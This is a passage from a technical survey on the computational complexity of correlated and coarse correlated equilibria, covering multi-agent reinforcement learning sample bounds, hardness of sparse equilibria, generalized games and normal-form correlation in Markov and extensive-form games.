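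SPoCMAR avoids the problem by finishing step 2 before starting step 1, so the learners at step 1 face fixed values. This takes many more samples, because the players must revisit every step in every stage. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (2023) reduced the number of samples with policy replay. According to the survey *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the players keep their learned policies in a common pool and draw one uniformly for each new episode. The 2023 paper also gave the first such bound for Markov correlated equilibria, with $\max_i |A_i|^2$ in place of $\max_i |A_i|$.

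Later papers quote the bounds with one more factor of $H$ than the originals, which amounts to counting steps of play instead of episodes. The table uses the later form and omits constants and logarithms. The last column gives values for ten players with five actions each, two states, three steps and ε = 0.1.

| Algorithm | Policy it outputs | Steps of play | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating every joint action (2021) | Time-dependent Markov | $H^5 S^2 \prod_i \lvert A_i\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | $9.5 \times 10^{11}$ |
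| V-learning (2021) | Depends on a seed and the history | $H^6 S \max_i \lvert A_i\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | 729,000 |
| SPoCMAR (2022) | Time-dependent Markov | $H^{11} S^3 \max_i \lvert A_i\rvert/\varepsilon^3$ | $7.1 \times 10^{9}$ |
| Policy replay (2023) | Time-dependent Markov | $H^6 S^2 \max_i \lvert A_i\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | 1,458,000 |

With five players instead of ten, the first bound falls to about $3 \times 10^8$, below SPoCMAR's. SPoCMAR's advantage over it was therefore mainly theoretical until policy replay removed most of the extra samples. The remaining gap between the bounds for Markov policies and V-learning is one factor of $S$. *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) still listed the policy-replay bound as the best known for Markov CCE, and in July 2026 Farina and colleagues described the optimal number of samples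 as an open problem.

### Low regret against arbitrary opponents

All these algorithms need a public source of randomness, at least to play the equilibrium once the players have learned it. In one-shot games, low regret is enough without shared randomness. Extending this approach to Markov games by treating each policy as a single action is impractical, because with five actions, ten states and ten steps Hedge would have to store $5^{100}$ weights, one for each deterministic policy.

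A better algorithm would have to exploit the structure of the game, but Brown (2022) proved in *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* that none can do so efficiently against arbitrary opponents. From one player's point of view, the others' policies determine the rewards and transitions, and both can change in every episode. Achieving low regret against the best time-dependent policy is then NP-hard, even with only three steps. Earlier results, recounted in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022), needed far longer games and assumed the hardness of learning parity with noise, the problem of finding a hidden set of bits from noisy sums.

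A simplified construction shows how three steps can be enough. Finding an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible is NP-hard even if each clause, such as "$x$ or not $y$", has only two variables. Let there be a state for every variable, with the actions true and false, so that a policy is an assignment. In each episode the opponents pick a clause at random. The first step leads to the state for $x$. If the player's choice there satisfies the clause, they earn 1, and if not, play moves on to $y$ for a second chance. A policy's average reward is the share of clauses that its assignment satisfies. A player with low enough regret would earn nearly as much as the best assignment, so one of the policies played along the way would be an optimal assignment. (A policy could give a variable different values at steps 2 and 3, but extra clauses that reward consistency prevent this.)

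Opponents do not typically encode a logic puzzle, and to reach an equilibrium, players need low regret only against others who run the same algorithm. Brown used this to design an algorithm in which the players learn locally in every state until their value estimates settle. It avoids the hardness result and reaches a correlated equilibrium, but takes time exponential in the number of steps.

### Sparse equilibria

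Foster and colleagues proved that low regret against deviations with memory is hard to achieve, even when all players run the same algorithm. Players who share no randomness randomise independently in each episode, so $T$ episodes with low regret would give a CCE that is a mixture of $T$ product policies. Foster and colleagues call such a CCE sparse when $T$ is small, and their proof shows that sparse CCE are hard to compute, even for a central algorithm that knows the whole game.

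The reason is that a sparse CCE gives away too much to a player with a memory. Take a one-shot game with payoffs between 0 and 1, and let two players repeat it for $H$ steps while seeing each other's actions. Suppose we have a CCE made of $T$ product policies in which the players' strategies depend only on the step. One policy $t$ is drawn at random, and under it the players use the mixed strategies $x_h^t$ and $y_h^t$ at step $h$. Player 1 doesn't know $t$, but can start with equal odds on all $T$ policies, update them by Bayes' rule after each of player 2's actions, and predict the next action. The prediction errors, measured by relative entropy, add up to at most $\ln T$ on average, because that is all there is to learn about $t$. The average distance between the prediction and $y_h^t$ is therefore at most

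$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{2H}}.$$

With $T = 1{,}000$ policies and $H = 10{,}000$ steps, this is less than 0.019.

By playing the best reply to each prediction, player 1 earns within 0.038 per step of what the best reply to player 2's actual strategy would earn. If the policies form an ε-CCE, with ε measured per step, player 1 gains at most ε from this deviation. So on average over $t$ and $h$, player 1 could gain at most ε + 0.038 by switching action against $y_h^t$, and the same holds for player 2. For some $t$ and $h$, the two gains therefore sum to at most 2ε + 0.076, so the pair $(x_h^t, y_h^t)$ is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. We can find it by checking all $TH$ pairs. An efficient algorithm for sparse CCE would thus solve the PPAD-hard problem of computing approximate Nash equilibria.

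V-learning's training phase consists of independent Markov policies, so these policies do not give the players low regret in general, unless every problem in PPAD is easy. V-learning therefore needs the shared seed it uses afterwards. The argument does not apply to SPoCMAR's output, which draws a new random number at every step. With 1,000 recorded visits per step over ten steps, writing that output as a mixture of product policies for the whole game would take $1{,}000^{10} = 10^{30}$ of them, and a player who remembers the past learns nothing about the next draw.

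The argument also assumes that player 2 doesn't react to player 1's deviation. If policies may depend on the history, player 2 can punish the deviation. Foster and colleagues showed that finding a sequence of such policies with low regret remains hard with three players, under the slightly stronger assumption that randomised algorithms can't solve PPAD problems efficiently either. For an unknown game with $m$ players, they proved without any complexity assumption that every algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in $m$. In one-shot games, a number polynomial in $m$ is enough.

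### Independent learning with discounting

The hard games above have many steps, but in a discounted game only a few steps matter. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* uses this to give an algorithm that lets players who share no randomness and never communicate achieve low regret, even against history-dependent deviations.

A player who deviates changes how often play reaches each later state, and these frequencies also shift as the opponents learn. The algorithm keeps these shifts small by making players learn more slowly at earlier steps. After $T$ episodes of a three-step game, the learning rates at steps 1, 2 and 3 are proportional to $T^{-0.7}$, $T^{-0.4}$ and $T^{-0.1}$. After a million episodes these factors are about 0.00006, 0.004 and 0.25, so behaviour at the first step hardly changes while behaviour at the last step adapts.

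The average regret shrinks like $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$, so halving it takes about ten times as many episodes with three steps and about 1,300 times as many with ten. In a discounted game, the number of steps that matter grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With γ = 1/2, six steps matter for ε = 0.1 and twelve for ε = 0.001. The number of episodes is therefore quasi-polynomial, about $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ with additional polynomial factors in the base. For fixed ε and γ, it is polynomial in everything else.

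This guarantee assumes that after each episode a player learns the exact expected payoff of each of their actions in every state. If players see only their own trajectories, the algorithm also needs every state to occur with at least some fixed probability under any policy that explores a little. The lock violates this condition, so the algorithm does not solve the exploration problem that SPoCMAR's stored policies address. The paper tested this kind of feedback on four small games in which every state had a probability of at least 0.05, and in all four the players' possible gains from deviating fell over 500,000 episodes.

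The paper also proves that, under ETH for PPAD, for every fixed discount factor and every polynomial limit on the number of policies in the mixture, there is an error, one over a polynomial in the size of the game, at which no polynomial-time algorithm finds a sparse CCE. The proof embeds the repeated game of Foster and colleagues in a discounted one. For the proof to cover mixtures of polynomially many policies, the repeated game needs a number of steps $H$ proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of actions. Discounting multiplies the rewards in the last step by $\gamma^{H-1}$, which is one over a polynomial in $n$, so the error has to be that small for the late steps to matter. The proof uses ETH for PPAD only through Rubinstein's lower bound for two-player games, so the new 3-SAT algorithms do not affect it.

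The lower bound and the algorithm match only roughly, because quasi-polynomial running times cover a wide range. It is also unknown whether players could do better if they had to guard against only Markov deviations, or if they shared something weaker than a common source of random numbers.

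## Where correlation stops making computation easy

The fast methods for one-shot games find some correlated equilibrium when each player has a short list of actions, may always choose any of them, and receives a recommendation for a single move. Changing one of these conditions can make correlated equilibria as hard to find as Nash equilibria. Finding a particularly good correlated equilibrium can be even harder.

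### The best equilibrium instead of any equilibrium

A linear program finds the CCE with the highest total payoff when the input is the full payoff table, but not when the game has a short description. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved that finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard in many such games, including polymatrix and graphical games. Part of the difficulty comes from the optimization itself, because even finding the joint action with the highest total payoff is NP-hard.

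Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, proved that it is NP-hard to find a CCE whose total payoff is higher than that of the worst one, so settling for a fairly good equilibrium does not make the problem easy. They start from a game with $m$ players and the NP-hard question of whether some joint action $a$ has a total payoff $w(a)$ of at least $T$. They then give every player an extra action, opting out, and change the payoffs using a number $c$ with $T/m \le c < T$.

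| Who opts out | Each player who opts out gets | Each player who stays gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | $w(a)/m$ |
| Exactly one player | $T/m$ | 0 |
| Two or more players | $c/m$ | 0 |

A player who commits to opting out gets at least $c/m$ whatever the others do, so every CCE has a total payoff of at least $c$. Everyone opting out is the worst CCE, since the total is exactly $c$ and nobody gains by staying. If some joint action reaches $T$, the best such action is an equilibrium with a total of at least $T$. If none does, a player who commits to opting out gains whenever nobody would have opted out, and never loses. No CCE then puts any probability on everyone staying, so every CCE has a total of exactly $c$. Finding a CCE better than the worst therefore answers the original question. With thirty players and $c = T/30$, the better equilibrium, if it exists, has at least thirty times the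 total payoff of the worst.

The ellipsoid method fails here because its subroutine has a harder job. Let $G_{i,b}(a)$ again be what player $i$ loses by committing to $b$. To find any CCE, the subroutine only needs a joint action for which a weighted sum of these losses is not negative. To find the best CCE, it has to maximise

$$w(a) + \sum_{i,b} y(i,b)\, G_{i,b}(a)$$

over all joint actions, for given weights $y(i,b) \ge 0$. Jiang and Leyton-Brown, in *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games*, identify games in which such maximisations are easy, and there the best equilibrium is easy to find too. For example, if the players in a polymatrix game stand in a line and interact only with their neighbours, the sum splits into one term per neighbouring pair. With thirty players and two actions each, we can work along the line and compare 116 combinations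 instead of a billion.

An approximate maximum is enough to find a nearly best approximate equilibrium if the error is bounded by a fixed amount rather than a fraction of the maximum, since the maximum may be negative. Barman and Ligett use this for aggregative games, where each player's payoff depends only on their own action and a short summary of everyone's actions, such as a market in which each firm's profit depends on its own output and total output.

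An extensive-form game is a tree of moves in which players may not see everything that has happened, and a strategy is a plan with an action for every situation a player can recognise. According to *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games* (2019), the best CCE of a two-player extensive-form game is easy to find without chance moves but NP-hard to find with them. The hardness proof builds a game from a logical formula. Chance picks a clause, player 1 names a literal in it that is supposed to be true, and player 2, who sees only the variable, gives its truth value. Both earn 1 if that value makes the literal true, so they can always succeed only if the formula is satisfiable. *Learning to Correlate in Multi-Player General-Sum Sequential Games* (2019) also lets player 1 opt out, which gives a tiny total payoff. If the formula is unsatisfiable, player 1 opts out in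 every CCE, so no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best CCE within a polynomial factor unless P = NP.

### Swapping whole strategies

Suppose a player sees one of ten cards and then bets or folds. There are 1,024 plans, but the player's strategy affects their expected payoff only through ten probabilities, the chance of betting on each card. These probabilities form a point in a ten-dimensional cube. More generally, in a polytope game each player chooses a point from a region with flat sides, and their payoff is linear in that point.

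In such a game, a CCE requires that no player gain by always playing the same point $b$, while a CE requires that no player gain by applying a map φ from the polytope to itself to their recommended point. In Hart and Schmeidler's proof, the mediator answers a deviation with a strategy that the deviation leaves unchanged. For a constant map, that strategy is $b$ itself, so no search is needed and CCE remain easy to find. For a general map, a point with $\varphi(x) = x$ would work, but finding fixed points is PPAD-hard.

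The mediator might do better by recommending several points at random. To test this, Anagnostides and colleagues use an imitation game. Given a function $f$ from a cube to itself, player 1 chooses $x$ and player 2 chooses $y$, with payoffs

$$u_1 = -\lVert x-y\rVert^2, \qquad u_2 = -\lVert y-f(x)\rVert^2.$$

Given their recommendation, each player does best by choosing the average of what they are trying to match. In a CE, each recommended $x$ is therefore the average of the $y$ recommended with it, and each recommended $y$ is the average of $f(x)$ over the $x$ recommended with it. So every recommended $x$ is a weighted average of the values of $f$ at recommended points. Anagnostides and colleagues call a finite set with this property a fixed set. A fixed point is a fixed set with one element.

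A fixed set need not contain a fixed point. Let $f(x) = 2x - 1/2$, cut off at 0 and 1, so that its fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. The mediator recommends $x = 1/4$ or $x = 3/4$ with equal probability, and $y = 0.146$ or $y = 0.854$, choosing $y$ on the same side of 1/2 as $x$ with probability 0.854. Player 1, told 1/4, expects $y$ to average 0.25. Player 2, told 0.146, expects $f(x)$ to be 0 with probability 0.854 and 1 otherwise, which averages 0.146. By symmetry, the same holds for the recommendations 3/4 and 0.854, so this is a CE, although neither 1/4 nor 3/4 is a fixed point.

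Fixed sets are nevertheless hard to find. The proof slows the function down to

$$f_\alpha(x) = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha f(x),$$

which has the same fixed points but moves each point only a fraction α of the way. If a few points form a cycle under $f_\alpha$ and α is tiny, they all lie close together. Their moves add up to zero, and $f$ moves nearby points in nearly the same way, so every move must be nearly zero and every point is an approximate fixed point.

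At any single speed α, averaging can keep a set of distant points fixed. In the example, 1/4 is a weighted average of $f_\alpha(1/4)$ and $f_\alpha(3/4)$ for every α, but the weight on $f_\alpha(3/4)$ has to be 1/4 at α = 1 and about 0.005 at α = 0.01. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore combine copies of the problem with different values of α into one function of more variables. A fixed set of the combined function has to use the same weights at all speeds, and they prove that at one of these speeds some point must be an approximate fixed point of $f$. For $k$ points, a number of speeds proportional to $\log k$ is enough. The idea of using several speeds came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

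The theorem depends on limiting the number of points. For every polynomial limit, there is an error ε, equal to one over a polynomial in the dimension, at which finding an ε-fixed set within the limit is PPAD-hard. Without a limit, one can start at any point and apply $f$ repeatedly. The first $1/\varepsilon$ points form an ε-fixed set, so 100 points suffice for an error of 0.01. The resulting hardness of CE has the same condition. Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, it rules out algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the size of the game and the number of digits of accuracy, but not algorithms whose time and output grow polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$.

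The imitation game has quadratic payoffs, but payoffs in a polytope game are linear in a player's own strategy, so Anagnostides and colleagues encode the squares in the polytope's constraints. They add a coordinate that must be at least as large as a piecewise-linear approximation of $x^2$. Increasing this coordinate lowers the player's payoff, so in equilibrium it stays close to $x^2$. With ten further coordinates, the approximation has 1,024 pieces and an error below 0.0000003. A constant number of additional players evaluate $f$. For polytope games, finding an approximate CE with a limited number of listed profiles is PPAD-complete at exponentially small error. For inverse-polynomial error, the proof relies on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture.

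These results grew out of a May 2026 paper, *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, which proved only that CE of games with concave quadratic payoffs are at least as hard to find as fixed points of contractions. That is weaker evidence of hardness, because contraction problems lie in both PPAD and PLS and may be easier than the hardest problems in PPAD. The October paper strengthened this to PPAD-hardness and added polytope games. In November the same researchers added its theorems to the May paper, so the two papers share one proof.

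The revised paper by Anagnostides and colleagues also proves, without any complexity assumption, that learning cannot reach a CE quickly in extensive-form games. A learner whose strategies have dimension $d$ needs a number of rounds exponential in a power of $d$ to bring swap regret per round below some error that is one over a polynomial in $d$. The best known method takes about $d^{1/\varepsilon}$ rounds to reach error $\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about $10^{20}$ rounds.

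### Restricting the deviations

A Φ-equilibrium is a distribution over joint strategies from which no player gains by applying a map from a given set Φ to their recommendation. It is a CCE when Φ is the set of constant maps and a CE when Φ is the set of all maps. Many choices of Φ lie between these two.

When payoffs are linear, the mediator can answer a deviation φ with recommendations whose average is the same before and after φ, so it doesn't need a fixed point or even a fixed set. Applying φ repeatedly for $M$ rounds from any starting point produces such recommendations up to an error proportional to $1/M$, and the ellipsoid method is much more accurate. The remaining obstacle is the number of possible deviations. If every map in Φ is a linear combination of $k$ known functions, called features, then each deviation can be described by a $d \times k$ matrix, and the ellipsoid method can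 search over these matrices. Quadratic maps in ten variables, for example, need 66 features.

Anagnostides and colleagues collect the running times. The table assumes a fixed number of players.

| Deviations | Payoffs in a player's own strategy | Finding an ε-approximate equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or linear maps | Concave | Polynomial in $d$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Maps built from $k$ features | Linear or quadratic | Polynomial in $d$, $k$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
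| Maps built from $k$ features | Concave | Polynomial in $d$, $k$ and $1/\varepsilon$ |
| All maps (CE) | Linear or quadratic | PPAD-hard, with a limit on the number of listed profiles |

An algorithm for the third row that runs in time polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ would give a fast algorithm for finding fixed points of contractions, even if each player has only one possible deviation. In games with quadratic payoffs, limiting the deviations to $k$ features thus turns a PPAD-hard problem into an easy one.

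### When one player's options depend on the others

An advertiser with a fixed budget cannot choose bids freely, because the cost of those bids depends on competitors' bids. Economists call such games generalized games. Each player has constraints on expected costs, which depend on everyone's actions, and a player's deviation counts only if it satisfies that player's own constraints.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games*, proved that finding any correlated equilibrium of a generalized game is PPAD-complete, even if the players can deviate only by committing to one strategy in advance. The problem remains hard with two players and an error of one over a polynomial.

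Two players are enough to show the idea. They have the same actions, and player 1 pays player 2 the amount $B(i,j)$ when they play $i$ and $j$. Player 1's constraint is that their action probabilities must equal player 2's. This condition is linear in the joint distribution σ. Let $h$ be the probabilities that both players share. Player 1's only permitted deviation is then to play $h$ independently, while player 2 may deviate to any strategy $y$. If $B(\sigma)$ is the expected payment under σ, the two equilibrium conditions are

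$$-B(\sigma) \ge -h^\top B h, \qquad B(\sigma) \ge h^\top B y \quad \text{for every } y.$$

Adding them makes $B(\sigma)$ disappear and leaves

$$h^\top B h \ge h^\top B y \quad \text{for every } y.$$

So $h$ is a best reply to itself, and therefore a symmetric Nash equilibrium of the game in which $B$ gives each player's payoffs against the other. For example, if $B$ contains a driver's payoffs from Chicken, $h$ must put probability 2/3 on swerving, however the mediator correlates the players' actions. Symmetric games are as hard to solve as general two-player games, so these equilibria are hard to find.

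The constraint plays the role that independence plays in a Nash equilibrium. It ties the two players' separate behaviour together, and the zero-sum payments cancel the effect of correlation. The full proof starts from polymatrix games. Bernasconi and colleagues give each player a left and a right copy, let only copies on opposite sides play each other, and require the left copy to match the right copy's probabilities. Under ETH for PPAD, the problem requires quasi-polynomial time even with constant error and a constant number of players, and an algorithm from 2023 runs in quasi-polynomial time.

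### Receiving the whole plan in advance

Backward induction finds a correlated equilibrium of a Markov game when the mediator announces each recommendation only as play reaches the state it applies to. In a normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE), the mediator instead gives each player a complete plan before play begins, as a traffic coordinator might send every vehicle its plan before departure. No player can gain by changing their plan after reading all of it. This requirement is stronger because a player can use a recommendation for a later state to decide what to do now.

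*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Player 1 can stop and take 5/4, or continue to a second step where both players choose between two concerts, Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. If they differ, both get nothing. The mediator picks one of the two concerts with a fair coin. Continuing is then worth 3/2 to player 1 on average, so backward induction has player 1 continue. But if player 1's plan includes Stravinsky, player 1 knows that continuing is worth only 1, and stops.

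Their solution is to use, in every state, a correlated equilibrium in which a player who obeys gets the same expected payoff whatever the recommendation. A player therefore cannot tell from the plan whether to expect a high or low payoff. The mediator also draws the recommendations independently in each state, so a recommendation in one state reveals nothing about how the other players will behave in other states. With both properties, backward induction works again.

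Such an equilibrium always exists, because in a Nash equilibrium every action that a player uses has the same payoff. The condition multiplies two unknowns, the player's common payoff $v_i$ and the probability of each recommendation, so finding one isn't a linear program. It becomes a linear program if we guess the payoffs. With two players and payoffs between 0 and 1, a grid with a spacing of 0.01 has 10,201 pairs of guesses, each requiring one linear program. For a game with $S$ states, $H$ steps, $n$ players and at most $A$ actions each, the algorithm finds an ε-NFCE in time $S(AH/\varepsilon)^{O(n)}$, times a factor polynomial in the length of the numbers in the input.

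The exponent grows with the number of players, and this seems unavoidable if recommendations are independent across states. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that, under this independence, the problem is PPAD-hard with two steps and many players, at an error of about one over the number of players. It is also PPAD-hard with three players and a constant number of states if the error must be exponentially small. Requiring equal payoffs brings back the indifference conditions that make Nash equilibria hard to compute.

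The algorithm can solve each state separately because the players see the current state. Hidden information makes this impossible, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an exact NFCE. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* that the problem is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, for any number of players who never forget what they knew or did. They used GPT-6.2 Astra to explore and derive the results.

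The proof starts from an approximate Nash equilibrium with a tiny error, which can be found by solving a PPAD problem. If players draw their plans independently from it, the result is an approximate NFCE, but it may involve exponentially many combinations of plans. Cheval and colleagues replace it with a distribution over a short list of combinations, keeping every player's gain from every deviation the same. For two players with ten yes-or-no decisions each, 221 of the more than one million pairs of plans suffice. On a list this short, the best achievable error is either zero or larger than a threshold computable from the game. If the initial error is below this threshold, a linear program over the list finds an exact NFCE.

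Cheval and colleagues also proved a corresponding hardness result for two players, but only when the equilibrium may use at most a particular number of pairs of plans, roughly quadratic in the size of the game. In their construction, a fair coin flip determines whether the players face a hard two-player game with $r$ actions each or a matching game. In the matching game, each player picks one of $m$ labels, and one player wants the labels to match while the other wants them to differ. A player who has read their own entire plan must still be unable to predict the other's label, so all $m^2$ pairs of labels must occur.

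The limit allows only $(m+r-1)^2$ pairs of plans, so almost no correlation is possible in the hard game. With $r = 10$ and $m = 8{,}192$, the limit is about 0.2 per cent above $m^2$, and the players' separate strategies in the hard game form a Nash equilibrium with an error of at most 0.034. As with sparse CCE, a short list removes the correlation that would have made the problem easier. It remains open whether finding an NFCE is hard without such a limit.

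Finding a good NFCE is much harder. Horn proved in 2026 that deciding whether some NFCE reaches a given total payoff is EXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either, whether or not P equals NP or PPAD. Deciding the same question for Nash equilibria takes only polynomial memory.
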